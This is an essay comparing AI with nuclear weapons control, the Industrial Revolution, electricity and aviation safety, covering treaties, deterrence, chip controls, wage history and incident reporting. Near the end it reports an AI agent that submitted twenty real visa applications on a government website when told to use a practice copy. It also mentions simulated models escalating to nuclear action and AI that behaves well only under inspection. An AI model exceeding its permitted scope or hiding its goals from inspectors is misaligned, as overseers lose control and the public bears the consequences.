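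The original nuclear regime is struggling too. The NPT's review conference in 2026 ended without an agreed document. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired that February with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers it unlikely that anyone can rebuild the old system of treaties now that there are three large nuclear powers instead of two. Supporters of an IAEA for AI can answer that the agency still sends out inspectors and that a weakened system may be better than none, but they can't present nuclear control as a finished success that AI policymakers only have to copy.

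China has gone further than the United States in asking for international institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation, according to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy. After the September 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry again called for the United Nations to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. That role could have very little practical effect unless UN staff had the right to enter data centres.

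### A Manhattan Project for AI

The wartime Manhattan Project had a goal that was easy to check by seeing whether a bomb exploded. The government paid for the work, gave it first claim on scarce supplies, and built plants for several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would succeed. This saved time, though a private company would have found it absurdly wasteful.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 annual report for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, aimed at "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons quotes both and objects to the comparison.

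"Acquiring" has a less clear meaning for AI than for a bomb. American companies already build some of the most advanced AI and sell access to it, so the commission presumably wants something far more capable. But researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Without an agreed end point, the people running the programme could always justify extending it and building more data centres.

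The strongest reason for such a programme may be safety more than speed. A single government project could stop several companies from rushing to beat one another, and it might guard its models better than they do. But Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of documents from the wartime project, which casts some doubt on whether a government project would be more secure. It would also give very few people a great deal of power. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She thinks the comparison is useful because in both cases one person's decision could harm millions. Nationalising AI would not remove that danger, and it might give the president control over model releases as well as nuclear launches.

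A crash programme also seeks the kind of monopoly that the Baruch Plan would have given up. A country could do both in turn, as the United States did when it won a nuclear monopoly and then offered to surrender it. But the way it won the monopoly made the offer harder to believe, because the Soviets would have had to trust a country that had hidden the bomb project from them while they were allies. If Washington raced in secret to build superintelligence, Beijing would probably distrust a later promise to share it.

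By late 2026, the American government was still treating AI largely as a race for private companies to win. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Manhattan Project was also driven by rivalry with another country, but the government ran it.

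### Deterrence

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the United States first tried to lock in its lead, until most of that lead disappeared in the early 1960s. Mutual assured destruction then replaced this strategy. Each side hid enough weapons, for instance in submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Since both sides knew this, neither could gain by attacking first.

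Both countries kept looking for an advantage, by putting several warheads on one missile or by improving their defences. Later treaties limited the things most likely to upset the balance. Defences could be as destabilising as weapons, because a country that can shoot down the enemy's missiles may no longer fear retaliation.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version of mutual assured destruction for AI, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres. They argue that no country would make such a bid, because each would know that its own project was vulnerable to sabotage.

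Game theory helps show what the proposal is meant to change. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth compares the AI race to two games that Cold War strategists used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. The scores below are invented and show how good each outcome is for you.

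| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| You race and your rival slows down | 4 | 4 |
| You slow down and your rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma you do better by racing whatever your rival does. If the game goes on for many rounds, however, each player can punish cheating by racing for ever afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that there will be another round. Cooperation is worth keeping up if its total expected score is at least as high as the score from cheating now and racing from then on:

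3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is at least one third. Kluth thinks that repeated play brought stability in the Cold War, but that AI is changing too fast for this to be much comfort. Another reason to worry is that if the winner of the race gets a superintelligence and can dictate terms to everyone else, there may be no next round, so *p* may be close to zero.

Kluth considers Chicken the better comparison. In Chicken, you should slow down if you are certain that your rival will race, since 0 is better than −10. But that gives each side a reason to look reckless, so that the other will slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues are in effect trying to remove the 4 you get for racing alone, since you gain nothing if a rival wrecks your project before it succeeds.

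The trouble is that nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that has already happened, while MAIM depends on stopping one that hasn't. A Cold War president who received a false alarm could wait to see whether anything exploded, because the submarines would survive. A president who suspects that a rival is about to build a superintelligence can't safely wait for proof. And the evidence will be murky. Suppose his spies watch 100 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognise a real bid nine times out of ten and mistake an ordinary project for one only one time in twenty. They will raise about six alarms:

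0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 ≈ 5.9

About five of the six will be false. If he acts on all six, most of the sabotage will hit projects that threatened nobody, in a country that may have its own nuclear weapons.

Sabotage also has less certain results than a nuclear strike. A country that loses a data centre can build another, perhaps underground, or spread the work over many smaller sites, so the threat might lead countries to hide their projects better rather than run fewer. The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States use AI to become more competitive, which rivals might struggle to distinguish from a bid for dominance.

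The proposal does have the advantage of not requiring trust. Countries can already spy on and hack one another, and they might well sabotage a project that frightened them even without the proposal. But they would still need a shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack, or they would find out only by provoking one. Baum and colleagues (2022) use deterrence for the opposite purpose, suggesting that countries threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. If that threat worked, it would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

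### Chips as uranium

Countries that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focus on enriched uranium and plutonium, which can be made only in plants that few countries have. Suppliers agree not to sell the equipment to buyers they distrust, and inspectors can measure what a plant is making. The form of uranium that explodes makes up around 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium in typical power station fuel, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent.

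Sastry and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to compute. Ideas and data are hard to control, but chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposes an international bargain called "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. The countries that joined would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep chips and other essentials from countries that stayed out.

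Counting chips can reveal a surprising amount. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company trains a model on all of them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed, the training uses:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

An inspector who knows how many chips there are can therefore estimate the largest training run that the site could manage in that time, without reading a line of anyone's code. (These are round figures, not those of a real site.)

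However, the estimate doesn't show what the chips were used for. Uranium comes in grades that are more or less dangerous, but the same chip can help train a model that reads X-rays or one that designs pathogens. The limit would also go out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb hasn't changed much in decades. Sastry and colleagues also concede that controls on chips can do little about model weights that are already public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared the most powerful models to nuclear material that people can turn into weapons, according to Digi24. If he is right, the models need guarding as well as the chips.

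People can also use chips from a distance, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. A company in Shanghai, for example, can rent chips in another country over the internet. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The department had moved in the other direction in May 2025, when it cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls on chip exports, because it thought the rule would stifle American innovation.

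Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. Even so, this is a familiar problem with denying a country materials, which delays it but also gives it a reason to learn to do without the supplier.

Export controls also differ from an agreement that both sides can check. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors solved a similar problem under a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25. The missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can yet tell a banned AI system from a permitted one. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot provide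 evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

Mauricio Baker (2023), who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, is more hopeful. He argues that governments could make the problem about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they focused on things they can verify, such as chips, and developed the methods in advance. His case seems stronger for training than for use. Training an advanced model takes a large data centre that uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, but someone with a stolen copy can run it on far fewer chips. Inspectors might therefore find where a dangerous model is being trained and still miss most of the places where people later use it.

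### The American-Chinese dialogue

Governments have begun to adopt a less ambitious policy than any of these. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026 (Kritski and Almeida 2026, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*). At their summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration now prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".

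Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares an AI incident channel between the United States and China to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that let rivals communicate and made accidents less likely to escalate. She points out that the channel is not arms control, since it places no limits on either country's AI and includes no means of verification or enforcement. A hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI incident channel resembles that promise much more than it resembles the Baruch Plan.

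Experts close to the talks openly borrowed from nuclear arms control. Shortly before the summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals that included a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. They feared that an AI system might break into a nuclear command network by mistake and leave the other government with minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* adds that China has made AI part of its arms control framework, while the United States is warier of anything that might slow it down. Bessent made a more ordinary comparison when he explained the plan for a channel, saying more openness would help "just like with any cross-border activity".

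In a speech in November, he said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He had earlier mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups as a possible subject for the dialogue. This subject comes closest to the shared interest behind the NPT, since neither government wants a private group to have a weapon that could hurt them both.

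After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Global Times reports a more general statement from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control. Some evidence supports such a rule. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played the leaders of countries in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. These were simulations with models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how often a current system would do this, but a general would still need much better evidence before letting an AI make such decisions.

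The agreement doesn't define human involvement, which could mean an officer studying the evidence for an hour or having eight seconds to press "approve". Jiang had asked for a shared definition because without one, the two countries could use the same words for very different amounts of control. Neither country can check by satellite how much control the other's officers have, the way it can count missiles in a field.

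The incident channel has a similar gap, because a government can't warn the other about an incident that its own AI companies haven't reported to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. But he said that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) likewise argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

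## What follows if AI is like the Industrial Revolution or electricity?

Steam and electricity changed how nearly everyone worked, so people who compare AI with them usually want to know what will happen to jobs and wages. They draw opposite conclusions from the same history, depending on which years they compare. Machines seem to have made British workers much richer and given them new occupations between 1780 and 1900, but many people had lived and died by 1840 without much of a pay rise.

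### Growth before wages

For most of history, living standards hardly grew. Angus Maddison estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that average world income per person rose by about half between the years 1000 and 1820, then more than eightfold by 1998. In Britain, where industrialisation began, the change was gradual. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares the yearly growth of output per worker with that of the real wage, or what a worker's pay can buy.

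| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Output per worker would take about 270 years to double at its 1760–1800 growth rate and 62 years at its 1830–1860 rate, which is still slow by twentieth-century standards.

Allen names the lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

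Allen argues that one mechanism explains both periods. New inventions made machinery more profitable, so manufacturers wanted more of it. But the savings that paid for machinery came mostly from profits, and it took decades to build up enough. While capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20, and the share of national income that went to profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40. Capital owners reinvested much of their profits. By the middle of the century the stock of machinery had caught up with the inventions, and wages began to rise with productivity.

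Other historians blame bad luck. War with Napoleon and poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these events mattered little because his model reproduces the wage record without them, but a model that fits one country's history may fit it for the wrong reason. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks workers gained more than owners did, but Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

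Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' buying power lagged behind output, but not that owners took the difference. Suppose a mill worker's wage stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. Her wage is now worth twice as much of the cloth the mill sells, but it buys her little more than before because she spends most of it on bread. Crafts finds that pay measured in the products workers made roughly kept up with productivity, so labour's share of national income changed little. He concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology seriously reducing that share "must look elsewhere". If that is right, Engels' pause is poor evidence that AI will move income from workers to owners, though it still shows that workers' living standards can take a long time to improve.

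### What the Luddites objected to

Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. In 1811, stocking-knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of a probably imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. They objected to employers who cut their rates, hired people who hadn't served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings from cut and sewn fabric. They had nothing against the frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old and which they used every day, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary price.

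In Yorkshire the Luddites did object to a machine, the shearing frame. Croppers had a skilled and well-paid job finishing woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and the frame did it without them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

People now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology, which is unfair to the knitters. An illustrator who complains that a company trained a model on her pictures without paying her and now sells cheap imitations has a grievance much like theirs. Payment and a labelling rule might satisfy her. A translator who loses all his clients is more like the croppers, and better terms for using the machine won't help him much.

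The Industrial Revolution created new jobs, but they often went to different people from those who had lost work. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and only about 40,000 by 1850, after years of falling pay. The railways were hiring by then, but a fifty-year-old weaver would probably have been poorly suited to the work.

### Why factories waited for the benefits of electricity

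Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, a term that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made standard in a 1995 paper. They emphasised that such technologies are widely used and keep improving, and that users have to invent things of their own to get the full benefit.

That need for further invention can cause long delays. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached half about twenty years later. The economic historian Paul David gave these figures in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), his answer to economists who wondered why computers had done so little for productivity.

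A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected it to each machine. Engineers built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was.

The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to tear down an old one that was still sound. Factory productivity finally surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

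Electricity's delay doesn't by itself show that AI will become more useful later, though an enthusiast can cite it whenever AI disappoints. Many inventions disappointed people and never became useful. The comparison supports optimism only if there is some reason to think that AI needs changes comparable to the new factory buildings that electricity needed, and that those changes will be worth the money.

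### Ten times as large and ten times as fast

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster, "over a decade instead of a century". He multiplied the two to get a hundred and said even that was probably an underestimate. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an earlier version in which he was less sure about the speed, saying the change would be "maybe" ten times faster.

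Hassabis is talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, which he thinks is a few years away. But he considers AI a bit overhyped in the short run, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

If everything in Engels' pause happened ten times faster, the sixty years from 1780 to 1840 would become six. Output per worker would grow by about 6.5 per cent a year and the real wage by about 1.9 per cent:

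1.46^(1/6) ≈ 1.065

1.12^(1/6) ≈ 1.019

If only the speed changed, the pause would be fairly good news, since workers in many rich countries would be pleased with a real pay rise of 1.9 per cent a year. The result then depends on what "ten times the impact" means. The table assumes that workers start with 60 per cent of national income, as in Allen's figures for the late eighteenth century.

| What becomes ten times as large | Output per worker after six years | Real wage after six years | Workers' share of income |
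|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the speed changes | +46% | +12% | 46% |
| The gains in both output and wages | +460% | +120% | 24% |
| The gain in output only | +460% | +12% | 12% |

If both gains are ten times as large, pay more than doubles in six years, but workers' share of income falls by more than half.

These figures rely on Allen's account of the pause, which Clark and Crafts dispute, and assume that everything speeds up together, so they aren't forecasts. In Allen's account, wages lagged because capital took decades to build up. Companies may not be able to build power stations and data centres ten times as fast as the Victorians built mills, and parliaments are unlikely to pass labour laws ten times as fast. If AI speeds up but construction and legislation don't, wages could lag for much longer than six years.

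If AI changes work ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, people won't adjust ten times as fast. Over sixty years, a trade can shrink as its older members retire and their children choose other work, but over six years, the people already in it have to change trades. The pause in wage growth during the Industrial Revolution ended because the new machines needed workers. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, more investment might not raise wages at all. We can't tell from the history of steam whether this will happen, because no steam engine could do the job a mill worker moved to next.

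### Normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a slower change. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They use "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. A reader can accept the description without the prediction.

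Their best argument resembles David's. They separate what a model can do in controlled settings from the products people build with it and from how widely people adopt those products, as Velikov explains in *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate. A better model doesn't automatically speed up adoption. A hospital that wants AI to read scans must still change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for a missed tumour. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's effects will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to make society more resilient and help AI to spread.

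The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls part of this reasoning a non sequitur, because AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, as an epidemic's can, without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. AI also needs much less construction where it is used. A company can give every employee a chatbot in an afternoon. But if employees then write the same reports a little faster, the company is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that reorganizing the work will take longer.

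*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents the idea as a worldview and calls it strange that so many people became interested in it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. One product is indeed weak evidence. But a prediction about decades is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any slow year to diffusion and any fast one to progress in the laboratory. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* suggests some signs that would count against continuity, including AI that materially improves its own training without human oversight, and disruption that overwhelms schools, courts and labour markets within months, when they normally adapt over years.

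In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the argument about diffusion to rivalry between countries. He argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, regardless of who invented it. Germany led the world in chemistry around 1900, but the United States pulled ahead because it had more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. On this view, officials in Washington and Beijing should worry more about whether small factories can use AI models than about who has the best one.

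Ding's argument is strongest if a technological lead brings no sudden advantage. But a government with a far better model might use it to break into a rival's computer networks long before the rival's small factories made a difference. AI might also supply some of the engineering skill that earlier technologies required, which would help countries with few engineers.

### Explosive growth

Some forecasters think human skill and organisation will stop limiting economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the research funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered growth of more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double about every 2.6 years.

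The argument is that growth sped up over thousands of years, starting long before steam power, because more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop lasted until richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy with enough chips and electricity could turn extra income directly into more artificial workers and researchers. The growth rate of income per person has also jumped before, by more than twentyfold on Maddison's figures, and anyone in 1750 who expected the future to resemble the past would not have predicted it.

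Critics answer that the slowest steps will limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. If a drug takes eight years of laboratory work and two years of patient trials, and AI did the laboratory work overnight, the drug would still take two years, so development would be only five times as fast. A superintelligence might find a way to shorten the trials, but somebody has to show that it could, for this and for thousands of other slow steps. The precedent is also limited, because a single acceleration spread over more than a century shows that growth can change greatly but is little evidence of when it will do so again.

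### The Pope and industrial labour

Pope Leo XIV chose his name with the Industrial Revolution in mind. In 1891, Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about industrial workers. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV spoke to the cardinals of "another industrial revolution" and of AI's challenges to human dignity, justice and labour, according to Jesuits Africa. When he launched his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, he called the present an "epochal turning point" comparable to the one Leo XIII faced, according to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*.

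The case for his comparison is that inventions alone never determined how employers treated people or who received the gains. *Rerum Novarum* defended workers' rights and criticised both unrestricted capitalism and revolutionary socialism. According to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, the Australian judge H. B. Higgins drew on it in 1907 when he set out principles for a fair living wage.

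But British real wages had been rising for about half a century by 1891, so the encyclical can't have ended Engels' pause. The Pope's defenders could reply that he is concerned with dignity as well as pay, and that people whose wages are rising may still work long hours in dangerous places.

Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas* makes the more serious objection that the new encyclical falls back on ideas from 1891 and 1981, such as fair pay and the problem of unemployment, which assume that people normally work in paid jobs. AI calls that assumption into question. Workers in 1891 could stop a factory by walking out, because the owner needed them to run the machines. If AI can do the work, a strike won't stop production, and people would need some other claim on the income, perhaps through taxes or shares in AI companies.

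### The evidence by 2026

People have adopted AI far faster than American factories adopted electric motors. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62 per cent in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly 90 per cent of those users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Results differ for use at work, with one survey showing a fall and two others a continued rise towards 50 per cent.

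Results inside companies look more like the early years of electrification. ENS-PSL (2026) cites a survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in a year, while many managers reported no change in sales per employee over the previous three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists studies that found clear gains on particular tasks, including 14 to 15 per cent in customer support and 26 per cent in software development, with smaller gains where the work needs deeper reasoning. A company can easily lose such gains if, for example, its programmers write code faster but wait just as long for approval.

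Companies also seem to be buying AI hardware before they reorganise work around it, much as factories bought electric motors before they changed their layouts. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a Goldman Sachs analysis, which found that spending on reorganising work was further behind spending on hardware than last time. Official statistics may miss some of the spending on reorganisation, since a survey by the Atlanta Fed implies about $280 billion of it in 2026. Some employees are also resisting, as the Luddites did at the risk of hanging. In a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, 29 per cent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, although both firms behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption.

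Economists disagree about whether AI is showing up in national productivity figures. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson saw a productivity take-off in the United States. A revision had cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker was apparently producing more. Another economist in the same article found no evidence of AI in the profit margins of most large companies and was unsure whether a delayed surge would come. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his assessment in March 2026 and now sees signs of AI in the aggregate data. But productivity can rise for many other reasons, which a year or two of figures can't rule out.

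ENS-PSL also cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that American productivity growth has run about 0.7 percentage points a year above its old trend since ChatGPT's release. In Allen's table, British growth rose by only 0.37 points between 1760–1800 and 1800–1830, when the famous inventions came into use. A modest rise is therefore compatible with an industrial revolution, provided that AI caused it and that it lasts for decades. Hassabis is impatient with economists who ask where AI is in the national accounts. Figures from before AGI exists can neither refute nor support a claim about AGI.

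The employment of young workers is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a relative fall of 13 per cent in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced people in the same jobs held steady or grew. Other causes may have contributed, since software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

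If AI is responsible, the pattern differs from that of the handloom weavers, whose trade shrank as young people stopped entering it and older weavers kept working for lower pay. Junior programmers and analysts want to enter their trades but can't. Their older colleagues may be safe for now, but firms that stop training beginners could be short of experienced people in ten years, unless AI can also do the experienced workers' jobs by then.

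### What no engine could do

Steam engines helped people make better steam engines. Early ones pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and later ones drove the tools that cut parts for new engines. But a human engineer had to think of each improvement. AI companies already use their models to help write the code for the next ones, and if a system could do the whole job, improvements that once took decades might take months. *Three Lenses* finds no true singularity in history, because institutions eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, but it treats self-improving and independent AI as a possible exception.

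Steam engines had no goals. A cracked boiler could explode and kill everyone nearby, but the crack was still there when an inspector looked. An AI system with hidden goals might behave well only during the inspection. Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of electricity will plan for unemployment and retraining, but may see no reason to plan for AI systems that behave differently when inspected.

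People who expect AI to create new jobs also assume that workers will fare as they did in the nineteenth century, but they could fare as horses did. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark points out that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived. Trains brought more goods to the towns, and horses hauled them from the station. Then motor vehicles took over the hauling, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were at work. The Institute for Law & AI's list of analogies for AI includes "labor enhancer" and "labor substitute" as separate entries. Trains were an enhancer for horses and motor vehicles were a substitute, so a century of experience with trains would not have shown what motor vehicles would do.

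People can learn far more trades than horses can, which protects them as long as there are some trades AI can't do as well or as cheaply. They also own property and vote, so they might keep a share of the income even if employers no longer needed their labour.

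## What do aviation, the internet, genetic engineering and social media add?

Nuclear weapons and the Industrial Revolution are probably the best-known historical comparisons for AI, but less dramatic events may be more useful to a company that has just had an accident or a legislator who wants to restrict a piece of software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that scholars also compare AI with aviation and the internet, and that the European Union's AI Act draws on product-safety law.

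### Aviation

About 185,000 people have died in civilian aviation accidents, and the Wright brothers had the first accident on the day they first flew, as Higgins (2025) recounts in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*. For decades the industry learned mainly from crashes. For example, it installed warning systems after pilots forgot to lower the landing gear.

In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find dangers earlier. Analysts now study data from ordinary flights, so they can notice planes approaching a runway too fast before one crashes. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than one in 98 million. He also calls the risk over the previous five years almost zero, although a collision in January 2025 killed 67 people. Daleo writes in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation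 Safety* that before that collision, American passenger airlines had gone almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash.

A crash in 1974 shows why airlines share safety information. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a small mountain 25 miles from Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. Investigators blamed unclear charts and wording, among other things. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. According to Econlib, United spotted the problem and warned its own crews, but TWA had no access to the warning. Aviation workers can now report mistakes anonymously and without punishment to a system that pools the reports.

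Similarly, an international standard called Annex 13 makes prevention the main purpose of a plane crash investigation, though families can still sue the airline. According to RealClearInvestigations (2024), the reason is that blaming a dead pilot does nothing to stop the next accident.

Airlines also had commercial reasons to cooperate. A passenger frightened by a crash may stop flying instead of switching airlines, and several airlines may fly the same type of plane, so a problem that causes a near miss at one can cause a crash at another. Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team agreed early on not to compete over safety. But these incentives have limits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) credits the safety record to years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and governments, but cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reminder that the work is never finished.

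AI companies have weaker reasons to share what they learn from failures. If one company's system fails, its customers can switch to a competitor, and a company that learns why its agents misbehave may also have learned how to build better agents. But a serious enough accident could turn the public against all AI companies.

Sam Altman compared AI to aviation in September 2026. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he called some accidents unavoidable with new technology and named as models the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* reports that he later clarified he meant that learning from small accidents might prevent large ones, and that he wasn't equating the attack on Hugging Face by his company's agents with a plane crash.

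An incident at Anthropic fits his description. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in October. Like United's narrow escape, it did little harm but could prompt other companies to check whether their own agents do the same.

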